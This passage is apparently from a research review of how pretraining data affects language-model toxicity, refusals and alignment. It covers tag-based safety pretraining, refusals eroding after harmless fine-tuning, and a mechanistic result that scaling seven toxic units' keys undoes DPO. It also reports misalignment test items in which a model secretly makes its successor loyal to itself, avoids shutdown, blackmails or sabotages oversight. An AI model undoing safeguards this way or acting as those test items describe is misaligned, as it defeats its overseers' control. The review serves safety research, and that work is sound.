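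The team mainly wanted to train a more capable model. After training on 160 billion tokens, their model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for standard pretraining on the same text. The standard model needed 240 billion tokens to match it. The team ran each experiment once, but repeated the last tenth of the standard run three times with different data and found a spread of only 0.1 points.

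To measure toxicity, they used Korbak's test of unprompted samples, but started each sample with Wikipedia's address. The address made both models less toxic, especially the one pretrained on labelled text. With the address, that model's toxicity was several times lower than the standard model's without it. The standard model's improvement shows that some of a label's effect comes from ordinary prompting. Web pages often contain addresses, so even a standard model learns something about what text from Wikipedia looks like.

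Using a page's web address as the label requires no extra annotation and avoids a classifier's errors. But Wikipedia differs from the rest of the web in style as well as toxicity, so a model prompted with a Wikipedia address will probably write encyclopaedic prose, which doesn't help a developer who wants friendly conversation.

Labels also don't need to be meaningful to help. Gao's team replaced each address with a random string and got the same average benchmark score as with real addresses, which suggests that the model benefits from learning which documents belong together. They did not repeat the toxicity test with random strings.

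### Labelling at larger scale since 2025

The largest recent test used comments instead of one-word labels. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. They used the SafeLM classifier from *Safety Pretraining* to find harmful documents, which made up 5.5% of the tokens. A language model wrote a short first-person reflection on each one, guided by a written set of values, and the team inserted it at a random point in the document. They did the same with an equal amount of harmless text so that the reflections wouldn't appear only next to harmful material. The reflections average 53 tokens and add about 0.55% to the training text.

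The experiment compared labelling with standard pretraining and with a filtered model. The filtered model processed the same batches of text as the standard one, but harmful documents didn't count towards its loss. This keeps everything else in the two runs identical, which deleting documents can't do. All models then went through the same fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations.

Across eight sets of attacks, every version with reflections complied with fewer harmful requests than the standard model or the filtered one. Adding the reflections only near the end of pretraining worked as well as including them from the beginning, or better. Korbak's team found the opposite for toxicity and personal information, but the late phases of the two experiments differed. Minder's team concentrated all the reflections at the end, and the conversations that followed were in the same reflective style.

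This supports the general idea that a model can learn from harmful text without imitating it, in an experiment with about 150 times the data and 24 times the parameters of Korbak's. It doesn't test control tokens, though, because a reflection explains what is wrong with a passage and a token only marks it. The team also measured compliance with harmful requests, not toxic wording. No comparable run since 2025 has tested bare toxicity labels against filtering and measured the toxicity of the output.

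### Where labelling breaks down

#### The label has to be there

When a model trained on labelled text gets no label, it behaves much as it ordinarily would, as the INST results show. It can also perform worse. When Gao and colleagues kept web addresses on every document to the end of training and then tested without them, the benchmark average fell from 55.7% to 50.3%. The cooldown stage restores the model's ability without a label but does not make it more polite.

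A company that runs its own chatbot can add the label to every prompt without the user noticing, but it can't do this for a model that people download and run themselves. Minder's team get around this by starting every reflection with the same token that later marks the assistant's turn in a conversation, so the label is present whenever anyone uses the model as a chatbot. Even then, the benefits shrank when the fine-tuning conversations didn't match the character established in the reflections.

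#### The classifier's mistakes become labels

If a classifier wrongly flags a harmless sentence, a filter deletes it and conditional training marks it as bad. By Bayes' rule, both errors have the same effect on what the model writes. If Perspective labelled the tweets that Welbl's team tested, with a cut-off of 0.5, the "good" token would go to 72.1% of those in African American English and 84.6% of those in the dialect closer to white American usage. In what a model writes after that token, the ratio of African American English to the other dialect would be about 15% lower than in the training data (0.721 / 0.846 ≈ 0.85).

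Labelling should still do less damage than filtering to the model's understanding of dialects, because the model trains on all of the text. This is a prediction, because Prabhumoye and colleagues didn't include dialects in their tests, though they acknowledge that Perspective's bias could affect their method.

Labelling single sentences avoids the trouble classifiers have with long documents, but it loses context. A sentence like "They should all go home" may be harmless or hostile depending on what came before.

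#### The model can still write abuse

Labelling teaches a model to write toxic text on demand. In the forum example, with 10% insults and the same imperfect classifier, the chance of an insult after the "bad" token is

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 91%

The same training lowers the rate from 10% to 1% with one token and raises it to 91% with the other. Prabhumoye's team warn that anyone who puts the toxic phrase in the prompt would get toxic text, and say they don't intend the method for that use. A developer can block the token on its own servers, but anyone who has the model's parameters can use it.

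## Do the effects survive fine-tuning?

Changes to pretraining data matter mainly if their effects last through later training. Safety training might erase these effects, so that models pretrained on different text end up behaving the same way. Or it might only hide them, and the old behaviour could return when someone fine-tunes the model for an ordinary purpose, such as solving school mathematics problems.

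Most of the experiments described so far did not include fine-tuning the finished models on harmless data and measuring toxicity again. Li's team measured its models after SFT and DPO, and Korbak's team compared early and late feedback, but neither team ran that test.

*Safety Pretraining* is the fullest test of both possibilities. Pratyush Maini, Sachin Goyal, Dylan Sam and their colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, trained models on different versions of the same text. They tested each model after pretraining, after safety training, and then after further fine-tuning on mathematics. They measured how often a model went along with harmful requests, so their results are more about what a model will help with than how rudely it talks.

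### How Maini's team changed the pretraining text

The SafeLM models have 1.7 billion parameters and follow the design of SmolLM2, a small open model. The ordinary training text is a mix of educational web pages, programming questions and answers, mathematics and synthetic textbooks.

The team first scored the text from 0 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). GPT-4o-mini scored a sample against a written rubric and gave a short reason for each score. The team then trained a small classifier on 10,000 labelled examples, had a 7-billion-parameter model apply the same rubric, and kept the higher of the two scores for each document. Taking the higher score catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. These false alarms do less harm here than in ordinary filtering, because the team reworked the flagged pages instead of just deleting them.

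An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3, keeping the facts and explaining why the subject was sensitive. It used twelve formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures. One original page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains what happened and how racism led to it. The resulting collection contains about 100 billion tokens.

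The team rewrote pages with scores of 4 or 5 as dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines, gives a reason and sometimes suggests an alternative. They often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or with roles such as student and teacher. They also turned the dialogues into what they call moral education data, which are articles that read like educational web pages and explain what is wrong with the behaviour.

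Finally, they marked harmful passages with a special token, the harmfulness tag. They inserted it at random positions so that it made up 5% of each passage's length, and never put it in safe text. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest compliance with harmful requests.

Unlike Korbak's control tokens, Maini's tag has no "safe" counterpart and isn't used in prompts. It is useful because the model learns to predict it. The tag makes up roughly one in twenty tokens in a harmful passage, so a model that recognises the passage as harmful should give the tag a probability of about 5% at each position, and close to zero in safe text. A rise in that probability can then signal harmful text as the model generates it.

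#### Decoding with the tag

The method that uses the alarm is a version of beam search, a way of generating text that keeps several partial drafts at once and extends the most probable ones. The team's version, Safe Beam Search, works like this:

1. Extend each draft with each of its most likely next tokens.
2. For every extended draft, look up the probability that the tag would come next.
3. Discard the half of the drafts where that probability is highest.
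4. Of the rest, keep the few most probable drafts and repeat.

Here is an invented example in which the search keeps two drafts at each step, and the prompt is a harmful request:

| Draft so far | Log-probability | Probability that the tag comes next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You will need" | −1.0 | 4.0% | discarded |
| "First, find" | −1.3 | 3.1% | discarded |
| "I can't help" | −2.1 | 0.2% | kept |
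| "That would be" | −2.4 | 0.4% | kept |

Ordinary beam search would have kept the first two drafts, because they are more probable.

The filter compares drafts with each other instead of applying a fixed limit, so it discards half of them even when all are harmless and keeps the least alarming half even when all are harmful. In the later experiment by Sam and colleagues, generation stops if the model actually produces the tag, and a developer can then show the user a stock refusal.

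### The same models at three stages

A base model only continues text, so it can't refuse a request the way a chatbot does. Maini's team therefore rewrote standard harmful requests as openings for the model to complete. The model with ordinary pretraining gave harmful completions for 44% of them, and the safety-pretrained model did so for 11%.

The team then gave every model the same safety training, fine-tuning it on a large set of ordinary conversations mixed with two public collections of safety examples. About a tenth of the data taught refusal, because the team wanted to compare their method with the strongest version of the usual approach. After this training, all the models had similar attack success rates on four standard sets of harmful requests, which the team describe as near zero. Testing the models only at this point would have suggested that pretraining made little difference.

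The team then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a harmless set of school math problems with solutions written out in words. Developers often do this kind of training to make a model better at one task. It is a good test because Xiangyu Qi and others had reported in 2024 that it can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it.

After fine-tuning on mathematics, the attack success rate of the model with ordinary pretraining nearly quadrupled, to 38.8%. The rate for the model with the full version of safety pretraining, with tags and Safe Beam Search, was about 8%, only slightly higher than before fine-tuning.

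| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 11% |
| After safety training | low | low |
| After school mathematics | 38.8% | about 8% |

"Near zero" must understate the rate in the middle row. If 38.8% is nearly four times the earlier rate, the model with ordinary pretraining was already complying with about one request in ten before any training on mathematics.

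The paper's headline claim, a fall from 38.8% to 8.4%, also comes from the last row, which covers models after an extra round of training that many deployed models never go through. Before that round, the gap between the models was small.

In both columns, the rate after fine-tuning on mathematics is close to the base model's, so this fine-tuning seems to have removed most of what safety training had added. The comparison is loose because the base models completed openings while the later ones answered requests, and because Safe Beam Search affects some of the figures.

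The changes don't seem to have reduced general ability much, since models with and without them did about equally well on nine standard benchmarks. The team also tried 300 requests that sound harmful but aren't, and found no sign that the safety-pretrained models refused more of them, although the paper's introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness.

### Which changes helped

To separate the contributions, the team trained models on progressively richer versions of the data and measured each one after the mathematics. The last two columns of this table show the attack success rate and the change from the row above:

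| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Plus rewritten text (scores 1 to 3) | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Plus refusal dialogues (from scores 4 and 5) | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| Plus tags and Safe Beam Search | about 8% | about −12 |

Training on only the safest text made the model less safe than training on everything. The team attributes this to the model never seeing harmful material and so not learning how to respond to it. The five-point rise is the smallest change in the table, so a replication would be useful. In Sam's later experiment, the base model trained only on safe text was also the least safe, which gives the result some support, but that work comes from the same group and uses the same data.

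Moral education brought the smallest gain of any addition in the team's figures, although they write that it brought the largest. They may mean that the total improvement was largest once they had included it, which would be true of whatever they added last. The order of the additions also affects the size of each gain. Refusal dialogues and moral education articles come from the same harmful pages and teach similar lessons, so whichever came second would probably have looked less useful. The table contains no model with moral education but without the refusals.

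The model trained on raw data did better than the one trained on only the safest text, but the later improvements came from adding material the team had written to teach good behaviour, not from raw toxic text. Much of this material is the kind normally used in safety training, moved into pretraining and produced in far greater quantity. So the experiment is mostly evidence about when a model should learn to refuse and how much of its training should be devoted to that.

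#### Tags early or late

The team also tested whether the tag has to be present in pretraining. They gave a model ordinary pretraining and introduced the tag only in the fine-tuning conversations. After fine-tuning on mathematics, its attack success rate was about 30%, compared with 8% for the model that had seen the tag in pretraining. They conclude that the tag's effect doesn't last if the model first learns it in fine-tuning.

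However, the two models probably differ in more than the tag. The 8% figure matches the result for the full method, which suggests that the model had also trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education. A fairer comparison pairs each model with one trained on the same data without tags. Tags in fine-tuning cut the compliance rate from 38.8% to about 30%, a fall of 9 points, or less than a quarter, while tags in pretraining cut it from 20.0% to about 8%, a fall of 12 points, or more than half. Tagging early still helps more, but the advantage is much smaller than a factor of four.

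Combining pretraining measures also seems to help against other kinds of tampering. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, edited the internal activations of these models during text generation. Refusals held up better in models with several of the measures than in models with only one.

#### When to start

Sam and colleagues varied when the safety text first appeared in pretraining, and also tested their models after safety training. With ordinary sampling, the safest models were those for which the text was introduced after 20% or 60% of pretraining. With Safe Beam Search, including it from the start was best.

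The results after fine-tuning on GSM8K are less clear. Sam's team write in their summary that starting 20% to 60% of the way through pretraining often gives the strongest protection, most clearly after this fine-tuning. But where they present the results, they describe starting at 0% or 20% as better. With Safe Beam Search, there is no such conflict, and starting at the beginning was again best.

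The models that got the safety text sooner also turned down fewer harmless requests and did slightly better on general benchmarks. The model that had the safety text from the start averaged 37.2% on those benchmarks, and the one that never got it averaged 36.1%. The clearest difference was on trivia questions, where they scored 12.7% and 6.0%. The rewritten pages contain facts that the safe text lacks, which would explain that gap.

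### Why the old behaviour comes back

Training on a few mathematics problems can make a safety-trained model write harmful text again, so safety training can't have removed that ability. Researchers have proposed several accounts of what it does instead. One, also from Qi and others, is that it mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. If so, training on worked solutions might make a model stop refusing, because it teaches the model to open its answers differently.

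#### A bypass around the toxic parts

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked at what DPO does to the parts of a model that produce toxic words. They used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. Each layer contains a block of 4,096 units that add to the model's internal state x. Each unit has a key k, which determines when it switches on, and a value v, which it adds to the state when it does:

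MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The function σ is close to zero for negative inputs and grows with positive ones. Adding a particular value to the state makes some words more likely to come next and others less likely.

To find the units that promote toxicity, the team trained a linear probe on about 560,000 online comments labelled by people as toxic or not. The probe correctly classified 94% of the comments held back for testing. The team then looked for units whose values point in nearly the same direction as the probe. One such unit raises the probability of swear words, and another promotes words like "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

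These units cause toxic output. On 1,199 of the most provocative prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2's average toxicity score was 0.453. Subtracting a suitable multiple of a single unit's value from the model's final state lowered the score to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245.

The team then applied DPO, using 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuation in each pair normally and the other while steered towards toxicity. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, while perplexity rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

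Lee's team found that the model's parameters before and after DPO had a cosine similarity above 0.99 throughout, and the toxic units still had the same keys and values. But the units switched on much less, because the state that reached them had shifted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that x · k for a toxic unit was 1.5 before DPO, giving a strength σ(x · k) of about 1.40. If earlier layers now shift the state so that x · k is only 0.1, the strength falls to 0.05, and the swear words become unlikely even though the unit is intact.

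The shift comes from tiny changes to the values of thousands of units in earlier layers. Most of these units are inactive for any given prompt, but GPT-2's σ gives an inactive unit a small negative number instead of exactly zero. Lee's team found that the values had moved in the direction opposite to the shift. Multiplying the changes by those small negative numbers reverses their sign, so they add up to the shift that moves the state past the toxic units.

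A bypass like this is easy to undo. The team picked the seven units closest to the probe's direction and multiplied their keys by ten. In the example above, this raises x · k from 0.1 back to 1.0 and the unit's strength to 0.84. The model's toxicity returned to 0.458, slightly above its starting level, and its perplexity did not change.

Lee's team did this deliberately, with direct access to the parameters, and didn't fine-tune the model on anything harmless. Their result explains how abuse could return, but not why training on mathematics problems would bring it back. One possible explanation is that a bypass made of thousands of tiny adjustments works only if all of them stay in place, and training on mathematics does nothing to preserve them. The experiment also used a single small model from 2019, and the toxicity was mostly swearing.

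DPO worked better on Li's 4chan models than on the clean one, but a more effective bypass isn't necessarily harder to undo. It is unknown whether those models would have stayed less toxic after fine-tuning on school mathematics.

#### A pull back towards pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that any further training disturbs what a model learned in safety training far more than what it learned in pretraining, because the model has trained on vastly more pretraining text than safety examples.

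They treat a language model as a program for compressing text. This is a standard equivalence, because a model that gives a text a high probability can encode it in few bits. A model trained on several datasets has to compress all of them with a limited number of parameters, and it does best overall by favouring the largest. Ji's team compare the datasets to springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the chain, the same force acts on every spring, and a stiff spring stretches less than a weak one. In their version the size of a dataset plays the part of stiffness:

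F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔKLᵢ

where |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i and ΔKLᵢ is how much further the model's distribution moves from that dataset's. F is the same for every dataset. Suppose a model pretrained on 600 billion tokens and then had 200 million tokens of safety training. The pretraining set is 3,000 times as large, so a small amount of new training would move the model 3,000 times as far from the safety data as from the pretraining data.

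Ji's team call this elasticity, and they tested two consequences. One is that moving a model back should be easier than moving it forward. They fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved a copy after each third of the training. They then trained earlier copies on answers written by later ones (forward) and later copies on answers written by earlier ones (backward). Backward training gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were substantial (0.159 against 0.202) and others negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). The two directions use different sets of answers, so part of the difference could come from the earlier copies writing more predictable text.

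The other consequence is that a model with more safety training should lose its safe behavior faster when it is then trained in the opposite direction. The team trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones, and did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples started out better, but got worse more quickly after a small number of unsafe or negative ones and ended up worse overall. The initial drop was faster in larger models, across a range of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of one small model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the same idea as a restoring force that grows as safety training moves the model further from its pretrained state.

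These experiments used unsafe data for the second stage, so they don't show that harmless fine-tuning has the same effect. A model trained on unsafe answers will become less safe anyway, by learning from them. The theory also doesn't account for the order of training, which mattered a great deal in Lu's experiment. It describes a single model that compresses all its datasets together, and only their sizes count. Ji's team acknowledge that they haven't tested elasticity across the whole of pretraining and post-training, because of the cost.

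Each of the models from Maini's team ended up near the rate of its base model, as elasticity would suggest. Ji's team also expect that cleaner pretraining data would make a model's final behaviour easier to shape, though they think it too expensive. But among the models from Maini's team, the one pretrained on only the safest text did worst, at 43.8%, when it should have been among the safest if models simply return to their pretraining. A likely reason is that models don't learn to refuse from harmless web pages, so a model that returns to that pretraining continues whatever text it gets, including a harmful request.

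### Filtering out knowledge

Filtering has had much more lasting effects when it targeted a body of knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would stay ignorant of a dangerous subject if text about it was filtered out of the pretraining data. The subject was biology that could help someone make a weapon, and knowledge of it was measured with multiple-choice questions that experts had written as a safe stand-in for the dangerous material.

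The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms. The stricter version deleted all flagged documents, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In the last stage of pretraining, which made up about a tenth of the total tokens, a milder version instead passed flagged documents to a classifier that could keep harmless ones. The filtered models were trained on some of their remaining text twice, so that all models saw the same number of tokens. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power of the training run.

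The filtered models did much worse on the dangerous subject and no worse elsewhere. O'Brien's team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on that subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, but the models resisted throughout. According to the team, earlier safeguards added after pretraining fail within a few hundred steps, and the filtered models lasted more than ten times as long as the post-training methods it compared them with.

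This test is much harsher than fine-tuning on school mathematics, yet the effect of filtering survived it, while the SafeLM model trained on only the safest text did badly on the easier test. The most likely reason is that the two filters removed different things. Answering expert biology questions requires many specific facts, and a model that never read them has to learn them one by one. Agreeing to a request or insulting someone requires words and conversational habits that are common in ordinary text. Longpre's and Welbl's filtered models, for example, still wrote abuse.

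O'Brien's models could still use the information missing from their training data when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model could search the web. This weakness resembles what happens with toxic prompts. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, helped, but no combination of defences the team tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information in the prompt.

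The experiment doesn't test refusals. The team deliberately skipped the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot because they only needed answers to single questions. So the results support filtering as a way to keep knowledge out of a model, but they don't show whether filtering makes the model better behaved.

### An image generator

One recent experiment did take models trained on different doses of harmful data and fine-tune them on something harmless, but they were text-to-image models. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on sets of up to about 8 million pictures, of which 0% to 9.6% were unsafe (mostly violence, nudity and weapons). They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, nine tenths of them written to elicit unsafe pictures. The model trained on no unsafe pictures produced unsafe output 16.6% of the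 time, and the model trained on 9.6% unsafe pictures did so 26.4% of the time. On ordinary prompts, all the models stayed at around 1%.

The team next fine-tuned the models on about 3,000 attractive pictures that four separate classifiers had all rated as safe. Every model became less safe. The cleanest model's unsafe rate rose by 8.7 points, more than that of any other model trained on the full-sized set, and the gap between it and the 9.6% model shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9. The order of the models stayed the same, so some of the benefit of clean data survived. Friedrich's team suggest that fine-tuning on good-looking pictures makes a model more capable and its images more realistic, which raises the unsafe rate whatever the pictures show. That explanation doesn't obviously apply to a chatbot fine-tuned on arithmetic.

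## Does hostile text change what a model chooses as well as how it talks?

Toxicity scores measure wording. Perspective would probably score a courteous email threatening to expose a colleague's affair low, and a foul-mouthed refusal to help a fraudster high. The attack success rates in the previous section come closer to measuring what a model chooses, since they count how often it helps with something harmful, but in those tests the user asks for the harm. Evidence of a hostile disposition would be a model that deceives people, hurts them or takes control away from them to serve some purpose when nobody has asked for harm.

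As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have trained models on different amounts of hostile text and then tested whether this changed their choices. The closest controlled evidence comes from models trained on different amounts of text about AI systems that misbehave.

### Pretraining on accounts of good and bad AI

If a prompt begins "You are an artificial intelligence" and describes a dilemma, a base model continues it based on what it has learned about how AIs behave. Much writing about AI concerns machines that turn on their makers, so some researchers suspect that warnings about dangerous AI help to produce it. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against the intentions or interests of the people an AI is supposed to serve.

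For *Alignment Pretraining*, a poster at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then went through midtraining, a second stage of 50 billion tokens with longer documents, higher-quality text and some multiple-choice questions. There were four versions:

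- The unfiltered model got ordinary text.
- The filtered model got text from which a list of keywords had removed most discussion of AI.
- The "misaligned text" model got ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves badly.
- The "aligned text" model got ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which the AI behaves well.

The synthetic documents included research papers, news articles and film summaries. Tice's team tested the models on 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from published work on AI safety. Each question offers two actions, and the misaligned one would help an AI pursue almost any goal, for example by bringing it more resources or avoiding a shutdown. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the model's own values.

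For 2,671 of the questions, the synthetic documents describe similar scenarios, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 come from a textbook and have no matching documents. These are the rates at which the base models chose the misaligned action:

| Pretraining data | Matched questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
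| About 1% misaligned text | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% aligned text | 9% | 6% |

Aligned text had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the held-out questions. Misaligned text added six points on the matched questions and none on the held-out ones.

The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, close to the 50% that guessing would give. The team asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would also score exactly 50%. The unfiltered model favoured one position more than the other models did. If it answered by position 80% of the time and chose the misaligned action in a quarter of the remaining cases, it would score 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 45%. The figure is therefore poor evidence that ordinary web text gives a model bad intentions. The model may mostly have lacked a firm idea of what an AI should do.

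A second test, TRAIT, comes closer to measuring hostility between people. Its roughly 8,000 multiple-choice questions measure personality, including the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. One question asks whether it is okay to destroy another person's business in revenge, and the answer options include hacking the business and spreading rumours. The aligned-text model scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the unfiltered and misaligned-text models. The filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on the dark traits, which the researchers attributed to its having learned so little about AI systems that its answers drifted towards chance. Post-training removed most of these differences.

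### After post-training

The team then gave every model the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO on roughly 260,000 pairs of answers. They also trained versions that got the synthetic text only late. Some got 500 million tokens of it during midtraining, and others got the same amount in a short final stage after midtraining, mixed half and half with ordinary midtraining text. The versions with synthetic text throughout got about 5.5 billion tokens of it, eleven times as much.

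| Pretraining data | Base model, matched | After post-training, matched | After post-training, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 29% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 31% | 25% |
| Misaligned text throughout | 51% | 27% | 19% |
| Misaligned text in midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 38% |
| Misaligned text in final stage only | 74% | 46% | 39% |
| Aligned text throughout | 9% | 13% | 10% |
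| Aligned text in midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| Aligned text in final stage only | 1% | 15% | 13% |

Some of the effect remained. The aligned-text models still chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model, and adding misaligned text late still raised the rate by about ten percentage points. On the matched questions, a system prompt describing the model as helpful, honest and harmless lowered the rate for all eight versions, but the broad pattern stayed the same. On the held-out questions, the prompt lowered most of the rates, but the unfiltered model's rose from 29% to 31%.

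Oddly, the model trained on misaligned text throughout ended up with a lower misalignment rate than the unfiltered model, 27% against 35%. Tice's team suggest that this may be another case of Li's finding that a moderate dose of bad text can make later correction easier. But the rate had already fallen substantially at the start of midtraining, before any correction and with the share of misaligned documents unchanged, and the team found no obvious mistake in their set-up to explain this. When the same text was given only late, the base model's rate rose well above chance, so timing seems to matter at least as much as quantity. Order also had an effect in Lu's experiment with safety text.

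Post-training made the aligned-text model slightly worse, from 9% to 13%. The team attribute this to a mismatch between their synthetic documents, which deal with deception and power-seeking, and the safety examples in post-training, which deal mostly with dangerous requests and toxicity. If they are right, training a model to be civil and refuse dangerous requests does little to improve the choices these questions test.

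The team also compared their models with public ones of about the same size. OLMo 3, whose post-training recipe they had largely copied, chose the misaligned action on 15% of the matched questions, and OLMo 2 did so on 17%. Both rates are close to the aligned-text model's 13%, so a developer can apparently get most of the benefit in other ways, such as better general training.

These results held up under harmless fine-tuning, unlike the refusals of the ordinarily pretrained SafeLM model. The team trained the models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, and each model's misalignment rate stayed near its post-training level. An early draft reported that the unfiltered model returned to its base rate, but the team withdrew that claim after repeating the test with far more data.

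But no choice of pretraining data consistently protected the model from harmful fine-tuning. Earlier work had found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad advice can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, which is known as emergent misalignment. Tice's team fine-tuned all four versions on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips about extreme sports, and every version became broadly misaligned. For example, when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the aligned-text model recommended absolute censorship.

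### The limits of the design

Tice's team tested one dose of synthetic text in each direction, about 1%, so the results don't show how the effect changes with dose. The late versions used less text but also changed the timing, so their results can't separate the effect of dose from that of timing. Because of the cost, the team trained only one model per version, and their error bars cover variation between prompts, not between training runs.

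The test is multiple choice, and a model that picks the right letter may still act differently when it has tools, a long task and something to gain. The researchers themselves say that the test measures "propensities rather than execution". When they ran it on GPT-5.2, the model chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time as a helpful assistant and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A capable model evidently recognises the misaligned answer, so the score reflects the role the model takes on, and a model hiding bad intentions could score perfectly.

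The filter was also imprecise. The team wanted it to catch all 230 documents that they had labelled by hand as showing AI or other intelligent beings in conflict with humans, while removing less than a tenth of the corpus. The filter deleted a document if it contained a term such as "OpenAI" or "transformer", or if it contained both a word like "robot" and a word like "dangerous". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents and 7.9% of the midtraining documents, which were replaced with repeats of the remaining text. The deleted documents included a news report on the ethics of military AI and a podcast transcript with an advertisement for a networking course. The filtered model's lower rates could come from losing frightening stories about AI, from losing neutral discussion of it, or from the shift in subject matter.

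The biggest limitation of this evidence for the question of hostile text is its subject matter. The synthetic documents describe how AIs behave, and the model answers the test as an AI, whereas a vicious forum thread shows how some people talk to each other. A model may well learn from it that such threads are vicious without learning anything about AI assistants.

One of the team's side experiments suggests that text affects the test scores much more when it closely resembles the test. They added about 880 million tokens of out-of-copyright fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind and loyal AI companion. These stories improved the scores far less than the documents written around the test questions, and the team say that those documents' similarity to the test may be the main reason they worked. If stories about a kind AI have little influence on the test, insults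 between strangers would probably have even less.

Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that hostile text could change a model's choices too, because training on a narrow kind of harmful text changes what the model chooses on unrelated subjects. But the harmful text in those experiments is written as the assistant's answers to users. Nobody has shown that the same effect occurs when the harmful text is other people's posts, mixed in with billions of web pages.

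### Does the effect reach conduct?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026 by Tomek Korbak and eight coworkers, describes an experiment with the same documents on a larger model, the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. Korbak also led the 2023 comparison of labelling and filtering. After ordinary pretraining, one copy of the model trained on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents, another on the same amount of the misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering, without safety training, which might have blurred the comparison.

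As expected, the copy given aligned documents did best on the multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, and the copy given misaligned documents did worst. The gaps between the three copies were smaller, though, and all three did much better than the original models.

The differences mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. Seven of these were conversational and tested for things such as deception in real ChatGPT conversations and willingness to sabotage human oversight. The two copies trained on synthetic documents scored about the same on five of the seven. The copy with aligned documents did better on a blackmail scenario, and the copy with misaligned documents did better on a set of difficult moral trade-offs. Both did at least as well as the copy trained without the documents. On tasks where the model acts on its own, such as coding problems that it can pass only by cheating,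 the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

The OpenAI team suggest that documents of either kind may make AI misbehaviour more salient to a model, so that it learns good behaviour faster in later training. They call the results preliminary and say that 340 million tokens may have been too few. Still, their test is more demanding than that of Tice's team, because the models had to do more than answer multiple-choice questions and had been through the kind of reasoning training that Tice's team left out. The results give little reason to think that a modest amount of text about bad AI makes a finished model behave badly.

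The results also fit an earlier argument by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* holds that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's alignment and that training in values and in reasoning both matter much more. Its example is Claude 4, which mostly behaves like the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be and little like the Terminator. The argument is reasonable for commercial models, but the gaps that remained in Tice's models show that pretraining can still have some effect when post-training is light.

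#### Saying one thing and choosing another

A later experiment gives a direct example of a model whose choices don't match its stated values. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a shipping business in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. The largest model had about 110 billion parameters, and most of its results were measured after training on 190 million tokens of these documents.

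The team then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same decision, so the examples did not show which motive was right. In later tests where the two conflicted, the documents determined which motive the models followed. The charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 92% of the time.

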